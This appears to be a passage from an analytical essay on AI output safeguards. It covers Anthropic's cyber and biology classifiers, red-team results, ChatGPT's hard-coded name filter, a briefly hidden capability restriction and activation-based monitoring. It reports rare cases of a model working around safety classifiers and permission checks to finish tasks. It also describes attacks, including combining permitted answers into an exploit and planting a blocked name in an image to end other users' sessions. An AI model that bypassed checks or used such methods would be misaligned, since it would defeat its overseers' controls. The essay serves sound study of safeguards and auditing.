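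Anthropic later proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. If the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the score is 0 regardless of the other factors. For example, a jailbreak that revealed a serious vulnerability before anyone knew of it would score high, but the same output would score 0 years later, when every scanner detects the flaw.

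This makes sense for hazardous knowledge, where the harm from a disclosure depends on what else is available. It would not suit a private record, because a better public model doesn't make a leaked diagnosis less harmful to the patient.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique, and repeated attempts could still succeed, although Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

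### Biology and the missing miss rate

At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions involved fallbacks. The average can be that low even when a small group is heavily affected. If biologists account for 1% of sessions, all of their sessions could fall back and add only one percentage point to the total. This is close to what happened, because the launch classifier blocked almost all biology.

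The usual test for excessive refusals did not reveal this. Through the API, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless but sensitive prompts, and Opus 4.8 refused 0.35%. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the classifiers and the fallback to Opus active, so a prompt that Opus answered after a fallback presumably did not count as a refusal. An operator who uses fallbacks needs to count them separately from refusals.

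On 7 August, Anthropic announced a revised classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Its staff consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewrote the rules for what to block so that they described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

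Harmful and beneficial research are difficult to distinguish because the same work can serve both purposes. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It doesn't say how often the classifier misses such content, and that rate cannot be calculated from the 85% drop in fallbacks. Suppose users ask a million biology questions, 100 of them harmful, and the launch classifier flags 950,000, including all 100. An 85% cut leaves about 142,500 flags. Fallbacks fall by 85.0% whether the revised classifier catches all 100 harmful questions or only 50, because a difference of 50 flags is too small to affect the rounded percentage.

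Anthropic may well have measured the miss rate on a test set, since "verified" implies some test. Without that number, outsiders cannot judge how much protection, if any, was lost in the revision, though they can see how much convenience users gained.

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. Its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes a fast classifier that detects whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model determines which category in a list of biological threats it belongs to and whether the user may see it. A false alarm in the first stage therefore does not necessarily block the answer. Fable 5's launch classifier blocked nearly everything on the subject, so a broad first judgement was much worse for users.

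### Fewer false alarms in Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, keeping Fable 5's biology safeguards and relaxing some of the cyber ones. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. Anthropic reports fewer mistaken blocks of defensive coding than with Fable 5, but more than with Opus 5.

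Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users, and 85% fewer for medical and biology questions. The 85% figure matches the August revision, so it probably describes the same improvement. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

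The safeguards still lower performance on some harmless tasks, as a comparison between the two versions of the model shows. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributes the gap to the cyber safeguards in a footnote, although paddo notes that the tasks have no cyber content. If Opus, the fallback model, completes half of the tasks that Fable 5.1 would have completed itself, the safeguards must have intervened in at least 10% of the tasks. Long tasks give a detector many chances to be wrong, so the safeguards can affect a benchmark like this more than ordinary chats.

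Users had trouble recognising this kind of loss. When Fable 5 returned in July, paddo recalls, many thought Anthropic had made the model less intelligent. An outside benchmarking company found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Users had evidently not recognised the overall pattern from notices about individual requests.

### Whether the relaxed safeguards still hold

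Anthropic published a measure of how often its classifiers miss harmful requests for cyber, but not for biology. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score on a set of harmful cyber examples covering each forbidden category. This shows that the new permissions did not open an obvious gap. It doesn't show how the classifiers perform against people who adapt their requests, which Anthropic tested separately.

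In a revised version of the automated red-teaming test, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to defeat as Fable 5. With more than 6,700 prompts, 10a Labs obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan, which hosts the bounties, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Gray Swan's test is the closest later one to the UK Institute's work on single questions, and its result is encouraging. But with no successes on 100 harmful questions, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, and an automated attacker may miss what human experts would find.

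Trajectory Labs, another testing company, sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that Fable 5.1 had given only help that its policy allows, such as fixes and explanations. In four cases, however, the testers got a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the decisive parts.

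Those four cases are hard for any safeguard that judges exchanges separately. Glukhov and colleagues showed that a user can combine permitted answers into a forbidden one, and here part of the work was done on a model whose exchanges Anthropic's classifiers may never have screened. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce similar results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to the attack, but the card doesn't report a test of that expectation.

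The model itself can also bypass safeguards. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A classifier designed to resist hostile users may not stop a model that works around blocks to finish its task.

### Stronger models and access for vetted users

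Anthropic soon needed similar safeguards on the models it had been using as fallbacks. It released Opus 5.5 on 22 September with the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model's cyber safeguards are about as robust as Fable 5.1's, with a temporarily wider safety margin. Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 on many tests, so sending a blocked request to the newest Opus model no longer guarantees a weaker answer.

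Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, again with cyber and biology safeguards and the same underlying model as its Mythos counterpart. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations with legitimate work in either field to apply for Mythos through the company's expanded verification programmes. These programmes use information about who is asking and why, which no classifier can get from the text alone. They also make the safeguards depend on the vetting, since an attacker who passes it faces weaker blocks.

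The potential harm from a missed request is meanwhile growing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the new model does not cross the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons. But he also cites an exercise from the system card in which teams of scientists worked with the model for 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

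## Two restrictions that users could not inspect

Users of Anthropic's apps received a notice when Fable 5's cyber or biology safeguards moved a request to another model. Anthropic had planned no notice for a separate restriction on help with developing AI models in the same release. In 2024, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT could see that certain names ended a conversation, but OpenAI had published no rule explaining why.

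To judge whether a block was correct, an auditor needs six things from the operator. The shop's filter for "AX-7741" could supply them all:

| Requirement | What it allows | In the shop's filter |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that someone can state | Judging whether the rule is reasonable | "Block any reply that contains AX-7741" |
| Decisions that someone can reproduce | Checking that the rule caused the block | The same reply gives the same result every time |
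| A log | Counting blocks and finding mistakes | Time, conversation and number of the matching list entry |
| A version history | Knowing which rule applied on a given day | The dates on which the shop changed the list |
| Notice to the user | Letting the affected person spot a mistake | "I can't share part of this reply" |
| A way to contest a block | Correcting the mistake | A form that staff read and answer |

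The log should record the number of the list entry instead of the code itself, because otherwise the code could leak from the log.

To reproduce a decision, an auditor runs the safeguard again on the saved text. Sending the customer's message to the model again is not enough, because tokens are sampled at random and the reply may differ. For a probe, the auditor also needs the same version of the model, because new weights produce different activations from the same text. Activation suppression requires more work, because the saved reply shows only the output with the edit. The auditor has to run the model many times with and without the edit to find out what it changed.

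The operator doesn't have to publish all of this. Customers need notice and a way to complain, while an inspector can examine the list of blocked strings in confidence.

### Six names that stopped ChatGPT

On 26 November 2024, a Reddit user asked why ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". ChatGPT displayed an error message and ended the chat instead. Within about a week, people had found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

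Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a hard-coded string filter on the model's output. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, so the filter was evidently in the ChatGPT application, not the model. It therefore did not stop software built on the API from producing false statements about the same people. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the error appeared even when the prompt did not contain the name in its normal spelling, which fits a filter that checks replies.

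The likely reasons for three of the entries are fairly clear. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed misconduct by others. Hood threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Scorza, whom Mind Matters identifies as a board member of Italy's data protection authority, had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI responded by blocking his name.

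Nobody outside OpenAI has a good explanation for why the filter included Zittrain, another law professor, or Faber. Techdirt accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge. The Ars Technica reporter replied that the filter plainly existed to prevent false statements about people and that OpenAI had not disputed the reporting. OpenAI's silence is weak confirmation, and preventing false statements fits the cases of Hood and Turley but does not explain the whole list.

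Because the failures were visible, outsiders could test theories about them, such as that OpenAI blocked people who sued it. But Turley told 404 Media that he had filed no lawsuit, and Ars Technica found that ChatGPT could write the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. Both outlets also tried the names of other writers whose work the *New York Times* cited in its copyright suit against OpenAI, and ChatGPT could write those too. Outsiders could rule out a theory this way, but they could find only the blocked names they thought to try, so the full list may have been longer than six.

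OpenAI explained only the entry for David Mayer, telling the *Guardian* that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and that it was working on a fix. This suggests that software helped select the blocked names, so an auditor would need the rules for adding names as well as the list. By Tuesday 3 December, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other five names still caused errors.

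The Independent also asked ChatGPT why it could not write the name. ChatGPT suggested privacy concerns, biased data and incomplete datasets. A model normally has no access to the code that filters its replies, so this answer was probably a guess and has no value as evidence.

Ars Technica had noticed the block on Hood's name in mid-2023, and a Techdirt reader had reported it at about the same time, but few people paid attention to the error for some 18 months. "David Mayer" probably attracted more interest because the name is common and no obvious person or dispute explained the block.

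### Harm to namesakes and a way to interrupt strangers

A filter that matches a name blocks it regardless of which person the sentence is about or whether the sentence is true. Ars Technica estimates that hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and points out that a teacher with a student of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The block on Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false bribery story, but also from giving the correct one.

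It also let third parties interrupt other people's conversations. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image with the name planted in it could end a session without the user understanding why. Ars Technica adds that a website owner might be able to prevent ChatGPT from reading a page by including one of the names.

Much of this damage came from what the software did after finding a match. If it had replaced the name with a blank and continued, the teacher would have had a class list with one gap, and a planted name would have been only a small nuisance. The shop could redact "AX-7741" the same way. But redaction would have been a poor answer to the original complaint, because a false story about an Australian mayor who went to prison might still identify Hood without his name.

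### A published policy with hidden decisions

Anthropic disclosed its restriction on AI development in the first version of the Fable 5 system card, on 9 June 2026. The restriction covered requests for help with frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing specialised chips for them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the central passage. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Instead, the safeguards would make Fable 5's help less effective through methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors", or fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights.

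Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It would have applied to up to 30% of those organisations' requests if they accounted for 0.1% of traffic, or 3% if they were heavy users and accounted for 1%.

The launch announcement did not mention the restriction, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026). It listed only the safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and included a promise to tell users whenever one of these caused a fallback. A customer who read only the announcement could reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 had no hidden restrictions.

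Researchers who had read the card began to protest within hours of the release. By 11 June, Anthropic had kept the restriction but revised the card to describe a visible fallback to an Opus model, as for the other safeguards.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic gave separate reasons for having the restriction and for hiding it. It was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the developers it was most concerned about to ignore those terms.

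Anthropic explained the secrecy when it reversed the policy. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that takes time. It said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

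The argument about probing has some support. Automated attackers often use the response to one attempt to improve the next, and they learn much less from a slightly worse answer than from a refusal. Deep and colleagues' attacker, for example, had no partial success to build on when every prompt scored zero. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises the awkward question of why Anthropic used visible restrictions against cyberattacks, where a bypass seems more dangerous, if hidden ones resist attack better.

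The claim that the restriction caused few false positives is hard for outsiders to assess. Anthropic may have measured them internally, but users could not have reported any, because they would not have known that the restriction had affected their requests. As *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out, user complaints had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more precise. Without complaints, the restriction could also have grown to cover more topics while outsiders saw only a model that seemed to be getting worse.

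The uncertainty could also affect people whose requests Anthropic never touched. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's ordinary answers are poor and every restricted answer is poor. Across all traffic, the restriction affects 300 requests in a million and would account for about 0.6% of poor answers. In an organisation where it affects 30% of requests, it would account for about 90%. A researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell which figure applies. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, this uncertainty made several safety researchers reluctant to use Fable 5, because their work resembled the kind that Anthropic wanted to restrict.

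A determined user could have tested for the restriction statistically, but this would have taken much more effort than typing a name into ChatGPT. If the restriction lowered the success rate on some tasks from 80% to 60%, a tester would need about 82 tasks with it and 82 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. For a drop from 80% to 75%, the tester would need about 1,100 tasks with it and 1,100 without. The tester would also need a version of the model known to be free of the restriction, which the general public did not have.

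Other critics focused on Anthropic's interests. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, who thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. These objections do not disprove the company's concern about safety, but they make it more important that outsiders can check the restriction, because Anthropic stood to gain commercially if the restriction covered too much.

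Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, asked in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for these requests too. When the company did so two days later, Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives with the visible version while the company refined the classifiers. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* soon reported a fallback while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader thought the work was high quality and said they would not have noticed the change of model without the notice.

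Visible fallbacks are also easier to measure. Anthropic reported in the card that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on the test, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. If the safeguards had weakened Fable 5's answers without leaving a record, readers would have seen the lower score but not how often the safeguards were triggered.

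### Which method was running

Anthropic's documents do not establish that this case involved activation suppression in a public product. The original card named three methods as examples, and only one of them, steering vectors, changes activations directly. Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads, and fine-tuning changes its weights. In the revised card, Anthropic wrote that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". This description fits a steering vector, but it also fits a small set of extra weights that the software switches on for certain requests. The original passage also did not specify how the system detected those requests, so it may or may not have used a probe.

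Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what the company called apparent distress. The launched version did not increase apparent distress compared with the unrestricted model, but Anthropic did not report whether it increased reasoning failures. Steering can have side effects of this kind, but the method is unknown, so the failures are not evidence about steering.

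The restriction also had a different purpose from the shop's filter. Anthropic wanted to make the model less useful in a whole field of work, while the shop wants to keep one fact out of every reply. An auditor can check the shop's filter by searching its replies for "AX-7741", but would need another method to check whether Fable 5 gave its best advice.

### Secrecy and opacity

The table applies the six requirements to ChatGPT's blocked names and to the original version of Anthropic's restriction. Both companies may have kept internal records that would satisfy more of the requirements.

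| Requirement | ChatGPT's blocked names | Fable 5's original restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that someone can state | Simple to state, but unpublished | Published, with a vague boundary |
| Decisions that someone can reproduce | Anyone could repeat the error | Users could not tell when it had acted |
| A log | Not public | Not public |
| A version history | Not public | A changelog recorded the replacement |
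| Notice to the user | An error message without a reason | None |
| A way to contest a block | None that was evident | Users did not know when to complain |

Even the changelog was incomplete. It only summarised the change, and Anthropic removed the original description from the card. People can still read the old wording mainly because critics copied it.

Some of these failures came from the operator's decision to keep the rule secret. OpenAI used about the simplest method available and could have explained its rule in a sentence. Other failures come from the opacity of the method itself. If Anthropic published all 188,416 weights of a linear probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, readers would still have to test the probe to learn which requests it blocks.

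An operator can therefore disclose that it uses a method even if the method is hard to understand. Anthropic's reversal, for example, made its restriction visible but left the underlying classifier as hard to understand as before. When a probe's output determines whether a steering vector is applied, ordinary code can record the result and notify the user. Constant steering has no such trigger, but the operator can still disclose that it is always active.

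Operators can also have good reasons to keep a restriction secret. A public list of blocked names would reveal who had made a privacy request and draw attention to the people it is meant to protect. In Debenedetti and colleagues' contest, some bots' reactions helped attackers confirm that they had found the real secret. An operator with such concerns can still publish the criteria for adding an entry, show the entries to an independent inspector, and tell users that a block occurred without revealing what triggered it.

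These two cases show that a large company can leave a simple rule unexplained for more than a year, and that one can publish a policy while hiding the restriction's effects from users. They don't show how common either practice is, because one restriction became known through the errors it produced and the other because Anthropic described it. A hidden restriction that produced no errors and was never described would probably have stayed unknown. The cases also don't allow a fair comparison of string filters with activation methods, since the companies, products and purposes differed, and nobody outside Anthropic knows which method Fable 5 used.

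### Putting activations into words

Better tools may eventually reduce opacity. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a method for translating a model's activations into ordinary text. It uses two modified copies of the model. One copy, V, reads a state h and writes a short description. The other, R, reads only that description and tries to reconstruct the original state. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

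loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖².

A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so V learns to include it. The researchers measured success as

1 − (reconstruction error) / (spread of the states around their average).

If the spread is 0.5 and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average state scores 0. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions missed 20–40% of the variation.

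The descriptions have already helped explain a model's mistakes. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. Researchers followed this lead to the training data, which confirmed it: they found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

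If a probe stopped one of the shop's replies, the auditor might learn from a description of the model's state at that token that the customer seemed to be asking for login details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such descriptions contain false claims at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the system named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

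This is a serious limitation for auditing disclosures, because many depend on details. A broad theme may be enough to show that a customer wanted a password, but not whether a clinic's bot was about to reveal the right patient's diagnosis or someone else's, or whether a chemistry answer had moved from textbook theory to a forbidden procedure. The researchers also measured errors only in claims about the text. They had no comparable way to check claims about what the model was "thinking", which an auditor would most want to know.

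An accurate description of a state may not explain why a probe flagged it, because the probe may have reacted to something the description omits. An auditor could check this by running the probe on the state reconstructed from the description. If the original state scores +2 before the sigmoid and the reconstruction scores +1.8, the description preserves most of what the probe detected. If deleting the description's sentence about login details then lowers the reconstruction's score to −1.5, that sentence accounts for 3.3 points and probably explains the block. If the reconstruction had scored only +0.1, the auditor would know that the description had missed the reason.

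Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not test their method on probes in this way, but they used similar edits to steer a model. When they changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and applied the resulting difference to the model's state, the poem changed as intended about half the time. Their systems read only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so their descriptions could explain only part of the score from Cunningham and colleagues' probe, which reads every layer.

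Writing a 100-token description of a single state takes roughly as much computing as writing 100 tokens of a reply, so describing every token would multiply the computing many times over. An operator would have to reserve the method for complaints and other reviews. The first copy also chooses its words at random, so a second run may describe the same state differently, and the operator needs to log the description that the reviewer read.

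Another approach is to build the detector from parts people can interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons, the small units in a model's layers, by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An operator who chose such a detector would probably give up some accuracy for a rule that is easier to state.

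Researchers are unlikely to be able to explain a large model's decisions completely any time soon. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical work. Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring only their text is riskier. Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models.

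According to Lindsey, Anthropic is starting to base production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, warning that many techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. For now, a reviewer who uses a generated description to decide a complaint should also have the original exchange and the probe's score, so that the decision doesn't depend solely on a description that could be false.
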